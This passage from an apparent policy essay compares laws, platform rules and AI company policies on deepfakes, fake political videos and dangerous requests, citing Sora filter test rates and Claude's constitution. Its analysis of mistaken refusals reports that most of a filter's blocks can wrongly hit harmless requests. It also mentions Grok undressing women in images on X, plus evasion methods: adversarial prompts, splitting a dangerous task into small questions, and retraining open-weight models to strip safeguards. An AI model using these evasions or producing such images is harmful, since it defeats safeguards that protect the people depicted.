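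The study also ended long before platforms' 48-hour removal duty began in May 2026, and it found no sign that the three sites were taking deepfakes down. It is therefore evidence that passing a law and losing one big site did not deter people, but it did not test whether removal works. Removal would probably work better on some sites than others. Website B seems generally to comply with removal requests, while Website A appears to ignore them and uses infrastructure linked to Belize. Posts on 4chan often disappear within days anyway, by which time readers may have saved them.

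Earlier closures had similar results. MrDeepfakes itself opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. Ding and colleagues report that after Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. That is a fraction of the files Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so some models may have become harder to find.

These findings weaken the case for relying only on laws against sharing, but they don't show that creation offences work better. People who ignore a ban on posting may also ignore a ban on making, especially if they are anonymous and live abroad.

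### Objections to punishing creation

In the United States, the main objection to these laws is that they restrict free speech. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, argues that current American doctrine protects AI-generated content despite the harm it does, and that none of the established exceptions, such as obscenity, comfortably covers non-consensual sexual images. Mei considers this a failure of the doctrine. If Mei is right about the law, a ban on making such images is at least as hard to defend as a ban on posting them, because an image kept private has not yet humiliated anyone.

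Several state supreme courts have upheld laws against sharing real intimate photographs without consent, but their rulings offer supporters of a ban only limited help. Those courts relied heavily on privacy, and a deepfake reveals nothing true about Anna's body. Supporters can better argue that the ban protects the person depicted, as the Supreme Court's remark about morphed pictures of children suggests. American courts would still have to decide whether an image affects Anna's interests before anyone else sees it.

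A narrow definition also reduces the threat to speech. The English offence doesn't stop Ben from fantasising about Anna, writing about her or drawing her. But it does cover some images with political content, such as a realistic fake of a naked president, which may be crude satire. The American exception for matters of public concern is one way to protect such satire.

A more practical worry is that a creation offence is hard to enforce. If Ben uses an open-weight model and tells nobody, the police will almost never find out, and critics can say it is unfair to punish the handful of people who are caught by accident. The offence is still useful when somebody does find out. If a woman discovers fifty fake nudes of herself on her husband's computer, the police can't charge him under a law limited to sharing until he sends one to somebody or threatens to. A creation offence lets them act while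 the pictures are still only on his computer. And if prosecutors can show who made an anonymous image, they don't have to prove who first posted it.

The 4chan requests suggest that a ban could deter more people than critics assume. Thousands of users asked strangers for deepfakes, so many of them presumably could not or would not make their own. People like this depend on a website, an app or another person, which are all easier for the authorities to find than a model running on a home computer.

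Some people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers. A 14-year-old boy who makes one of a classmate can fall under laws on child abuse images that legislators wrote with adult offenders in mind. He has seriously wronged her, but a criminal record may do him lasting damage without helping her. Prosecutors can send such cases to schools or youth services, although they may not treat every child alike. A ban on the app he used would have protected her without anyone having to prosecute him.

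## How AI companies set rules for generating and for sharing

A company can set different rules for generating and sharing content without a law requiring it. OpenAI did this with Sora, a video app it closed in April 2026, for which it both provided the AI and ran the sharing platform.

### Sora's two levels of rules

OpenAI's general usage policies applied to every video. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes a further set of rules, the Sora Distribution Guidelines, for the feed and other places where users showed their work, such as their galleries. Under these guidelines OpenAI could remove:

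- graphic sexual or violent content, extremist propaganda and hateful content
- content that depicted or promoted self-harm or disordered eating, glorified depression, or encouraged unhealthy diets and exercise
- bullying, and criticism or comparison of people's appearance
- dangerous challenges that minors might copy, and promotion of drugs and other age-restricted goods
- low-quality engagement bait
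- living people's likenesses without their consent, some depictions of dead public figures, and possible infringements of intellectual property

Several of these overlap with the general policies, but the rule on engagement bait makes sense only if there is an audience.

In Sora's system card, OpenAI explained that its filters aimed to keep the public feed within its policies for under-18s, whatever the user's age. An adult might therefore have made and kept a video too grim for a 14-year-old, but was not supposed to share it in the feed, even with other adults. This protected teenagers without requiring OpenAI to know which viewers were teenagers. It also restricted what willing adults could watch there. A separate feed for adults would have avoided that restriction, but only with reliable age checks.

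OpenAI's rules for Sora blocked the most serious requests even when the video would stay private. At launch, Sora would not make videos of public figures from text prompts, and it blocked videos of other real people unless they had agreed to appear through a feature called cameo. Under those rules, OpenAI would have refused both the mayor's video and Ben's deepfake of Anna.

OpenAI evaluated its generation checks with thousands of prompts from testers who had tried to get round them. It ran these prompts through a version of the model built not to refuse, graded the results, and then recorded what the full set of filters did.

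| Category | Unsafe content missed | Harmless content wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a real person's likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Graphic violence | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks the rules | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

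The self-harm filter let through less unsafe content than the other filters and wrongly blocked more harmless content, as one would expect from a low harm threshold. Because the prompts came from people trying to defeat the filters, the figures don't show how often the filters wrongly blocked ordinary users. OpenAI also gave no separate figures for the feed's stricter filters, so it is unclear how much content it allowed in private but kept out of the feed.

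The feed rules applied only inside Sora. A user could download a watermarked video and post it on a platform with different rules.

### Private use under current policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* have no general exemption for outputs that stay private. Their wording applies to the five test cases roughly as follows.

| Test case | OpenAI | Anthropic | Does private use change the answer? |
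|---|---|---|---|
| Violent short story | No general ban for adults | Allowed unless it glorifies or trivialises graphic violence | No |
| Sexual deepfake | Banned | Banned | No |
| Politician's video | Banned without consent if it "could confuse authenticity" | Banned if deceptive; clearly disclosed satire is allowed | Perhaps, under OpenAI's rule |
| False accusation | Human review required if the landlord automates the decision | Human review and disclosure required if AI recommends a decision | No |
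| Nerve agent instructions | Banned | Banned | No |

The mayor's video confuses nobody about its authenticity while it stays private. But the word "could" may also cover people who see the video after a leak. OpenAI also separately bans deceit and election interference. It has been more permissive about still pictures than it was with Sora. According to its March 2025 system card for ChatGPT's image generator, users could make images of adult public figures who had not opted out.

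Anthropic's policy bans both creating and distributing non-consensual intimate images, so Ben would break it just by asking for one. The policy also bans all sexually explicit content, including private erotic chats that involve no real person. Unlike a state, a company may set a rule that broad for its own reasons.

Usage policies are hard to apply to the false accusation because the landlord did nothing wrong by asking a question. Anthropic's rules on high-risk uses come closest to helping the tenant. If someone uses Claude to recommend approving or denying a rental application, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. This would give the tenant a reason to ask what the chatbot had written about him. However, the rules exclude research that stops short of a recommendation, so a landlord who asks only whether the man has a criminal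 record may not have to meet either requirement.

Some of Anthropic's rules depend on how outputs are distributed. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A new section, in effect since November 12, bans such campaigns, including spreading content through supposedly independent outlets to hide its common source. The same persuasive article may be allowed when a historian requests it for study and banned when a propagandist places it on twenty fake news sites.

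Google, xAI and Midjourney have not exempted private use either. Google's December 2024 prohibited use policy for generative AI banned non-consensual intimate images and deceptive impersonation. It allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, which could cover the murder story whether or not anyone else read it. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people and the development of chemical weapons. A year later, Grok edited images on X to undress women, which shows that a written policy is a poor guide to what a model will do.

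Midjourney, an image generator, is the clearest example of a company applying its rules to private outputs. It shows users' images publicly by default and sells a "stealth" mode that hides them, but its community guidelines have applied to private images as well. Someone who paid for stealth mode could hide a gory picture but was still not allowed to make it. Because Midjourney generates images, its rules have little bearing on the false accusation or the written nerve agent instructions. In the other test cases, hiding an image did not expand what the user was allowed to make.

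### How OpenAI's models are meant to decide

Usage policies are rules for customers, but OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version, organised around five values, on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Publication is a foreseeable consequence of making a fake video, so the model can account for it even if the requester has not mentioned it.

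The new version also tells models to use conversations and memories as evidence of what a user intends. A man's claim that he wants the mayor's video as a private joke is less believable if he has already spent an hour asking how to reach undecided voters.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found the same absolute prohibitions and fundamentally the same order of priority among instructions. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) prohibited models from helping anyone create chemical weapons or child sexual abuse material. Users cannot override rules at that level, even by promising to keep the output private. OpenAI may vary the rules at the next level down with the user's age or the product in which the model runs, so it could make a model stricter in an app that posts outputs publicly than in an ordinary chat.

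### Imagining everyone who might send the same message

Anthropic's main document for Claude, a constitution published in January 2026, puts more weight on character and judgment than on fixed rules. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message and ask which response would be the best policy for all of them. Each answer is in effect a policy because a model tends to answer similar messages in similar ways.

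The constitution describes two extremes. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others, because the tasks are so dangerous. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is low or the benefit is high. The nerve agent instructions are an example of the first kind, and the murder story is an example of the second. The imagined senders requesting the mayor's video include both satirists and people who want to deceive voters, so the chance of publication affects the decision much as it does in the formula for expected harm.

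If the requester adds that the video is "only for me", Claude has to imagine everyone who would send the request with those words. If the words reliably got Claude to make the video, people who planned to publish it would learn to add them.

The same reasoning helps Claude respond to a person who splits a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. Each question might be fine on its own, but few innocent people would ask all of them in that order.

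Honest users can fairly complain that their answers are chosen with strangers in mind. Anthropic reduces this problem in some fields by checking who is asking. People can apply to its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which can give them access with adjusted safeguards. Like Mill's register of poison buyers, these programmes let people with a legitimate use obtain a risky product. Verification works better than a promise of privacy because a company can confirm that someone works in a laboratory, but not that she will never forward a file. It does little for curious amateurs, and applicants have to give up some anonymity.

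### Rules about conversations that nobody shares

Anthropic's November policy also bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. This rule applies whether or not the conversation is shared, and it can apply even when the conversation depicts no real person.

CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* quotes Anthropic as saying the ban covers only extreme cases of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) reports that ordinary frustration, criticism and legitimate testing remain acceptable, and that Claude enforces the ban mainly by ending the conversation. The ban should not apply to the man with the murder story, since he is writing fiction and his cruelty targets an invented neighbour rather than Claude.

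Whether the ban fits the harm principle depends on whether Claude can be harmed. If it can, Mill's protection for conduct that affects only oneself does not apply, because the user's conduct also affects Claude. Anthropic's constitution describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. A small chance of harm can justify a small burden, such as losing a conversation that the user had no purpose in continuing. Suspending his account would need a stronger justification, although the policy's general terms allow suspension for any violation. If Claude cannot be harmed, the ban needs a different justification, either the user's character or the company's freedom to choose what its product will do.

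OpenAI's checks for violence can have much heavier consequences. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reports that the company referred more than 200 cases over possible violence it detected on ChatGPT. Its policy is to notify the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. OpenAI did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from, so outsiders cannot judge how often it was right.

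OpenAI pointed to a case in Brazil, where police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The company had passed information to the FBI, which sent it to the Brazilian authorities. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies, which could show whether it discouraged the alleged plan or helped develop it.

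On October 30, OpenAI announced further limits that apply whether or not anyone shares the answer. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, and it will be able to end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no sign of violent intent. OpenAI has also promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing error rates for the system that guesses users' ages. If that system mistook an adult novelist for a teenager, the novelist would get less information about weapons when researching a crime scene.

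### Provider or platform

Whether a check works best at the AI provider or at the platform where the output is shared depends on which facts determine the harm. A provider can see the request and often the conversation that led to it, but it rarely sees the audience. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that when a business builds an app on OpenAI's models, the model may lack information about whether a separate user exists or what that person will see. A platform can see who receives a post, how fast it spreads and whether the person depicted complains, but it usually can't see the prompt or the drafts.

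The content of the nerve agent instructions is reason enough for the provider to refuse. Only the provider can prevent the false accusation, because the landlord never posts it. How to treat the mayor's video depends much more on timing, captions and audience, which the platform can judge better. Neither company can directly observe that Anna did not consent to the sexual deepfake. The provider can reasonably assume she did not, since people who have agreed to appear in pornography have other ways to prove their consent. A platform that waits for Anna's complaint acts only after people have seen the video.

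Fisher, Howard and Kira (2024) argue in *Moderating Synthetic Content* that platforms should apply the same general rules to AI-generated and human-made content. They think AI greatly increases the amount of harmful content but does not create a different kind of threat, so platforms should improve and enforce the rules they already have. A video of a lookalike actor playing the mayor can deceive voters just as well as an AI-generated one.

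Applying the same removal standard to AI-generated videos and other videos has a practical advantage, because a platform doesn't have to work out how someone made a video before removing it. A stricter standard for AI content would also give people a reason to strip out watermarks. Platforms that use the same standard can still label videos to tell viewers where they came from.

Volume is the main difficulty. Platforms can often catch repeated uploads by comparing them with files they have already removed, but AI can produce a thousand different versions of the mayor's confession, and each may need a separate judgment. Fisher, Howard and Kira propose better enforcement, which is sound in principle but could become expensive, and a small platform may not manage it. Their rule also leaves private use to providers, since a platform has nothing to moderate until someone uploads a file.

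Companies that run both an AI generator and the platform where its outputs are shared can apply some rules at generation and others at sharing. OpenAI did this with Sora, and Gao and colleagues found platforms doing the same with their built-in AI tools. X could also see both what users requested and who would see the result, but it let Grok post images of digitally undressed people as replies.

AI agents carry out tasks as well as writing text, so their providers can sometimes see how an output is shared. If a woman asks a chatbot for a vicious letter to her father, the provider doesn't know whether she will send it, but if she then tells the chatbot to email it to him, the provider knows who will receive it and when. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec called for extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, and gave sending an email as an example. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version adds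 that a user might later regret an angry email, and that the model may raise this but should leave the choice to the user. An agent can therefore follow looser rules when drafting the letter than when sending it.

### The cost of mistaken refusals

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools and users' discussions of them on Reddit. Moderation often blocked malicious requests, but wrongful blocks and poor support afterwards frequently frustrated users. The policies usually gave little detail about how the companies enforced them or how users could appeal. Reddit attracts people with complaints, so the study is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it happens.

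Most of an accurate filter's refusals can be mistakes if few requests are harmful, as with screening stories for real threats. Suppose users send a million requests and 1% of them break the rule on violence. At the rates in Sora's test, the filter would block 9,510 of the 10,000 harmful requests and 29,700 (3%) of the 990,000 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of its refusals would be wrong. Ordinary requests are probably easier to classify than the test prompts. But even if the filter wrongly blocked only 0.3% of harmless requests, about a quarter of its refusals would be mistakes.

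A mistaken refusal at the generation stage is also easy to overlook. The man who wanted a murder story has nothing to show anyone, and he may not know whether he broke a rule, although Anthropic's policy states that a block does not by itself mean the user has violated it. But if a platform wrongly removes a finished story, readers may notice that it has disappeared, and its author still has the text, can appeal, and can publish it somewhere else.

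The risk of wrongly allowing harmful content is a reason to check earlier, when the content is generated. If a platform takes six hours to remove a sexual deepfake, Anna's colleagues may already have copies. Wrongful refusals are therefore a good reason to delay checks on fiction and satire until the work is shared, but not to delay checks on content that does lasting damage as soon as a few people see it.

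### What open-weight models change

Someone who turns to an open-weight model after a refusal can also retrain it to remove any safeguards its developer built in. The developer may have published a usage policy, but it cannot see the person's conversations and has no account to suspend.

This weakens some generation-stage rules more than others. Refusing to write a murder story mostly sends the reader to another tool. Refusing to make a sexual deepfake achieves more, because the 4chan requests suggest that many people who want one can't or won't run a model themselves. The newest hosted models may be more helpful with the nerve agent instructions than any model available for download. If so, refusing delays an attacker, and even a few months could give the authorities time to notice him or restrict the materials he needs.

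A platform's rules, by contrast, apply to an upload regardless of which model produced it. This strengthens Fisher, Howard and Kira's case for judging content by its effects. But platform rules don't help with the false accusation or the nerve agent instructions, which cause harm without being uploaded.

OpenAI also bans customers from using its outputs to train competing models, partly because such training can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. The ban serves OpenAI's commercial interests too. Violations are hard to detect once someone has saved the outputs.

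If the developer of an open-weight model applied Anthropic's exercise before releasing it, the developer would have to include people who will remove the safeguards among those it imagined. It would therefore need to judge what the model can do without safeguards.
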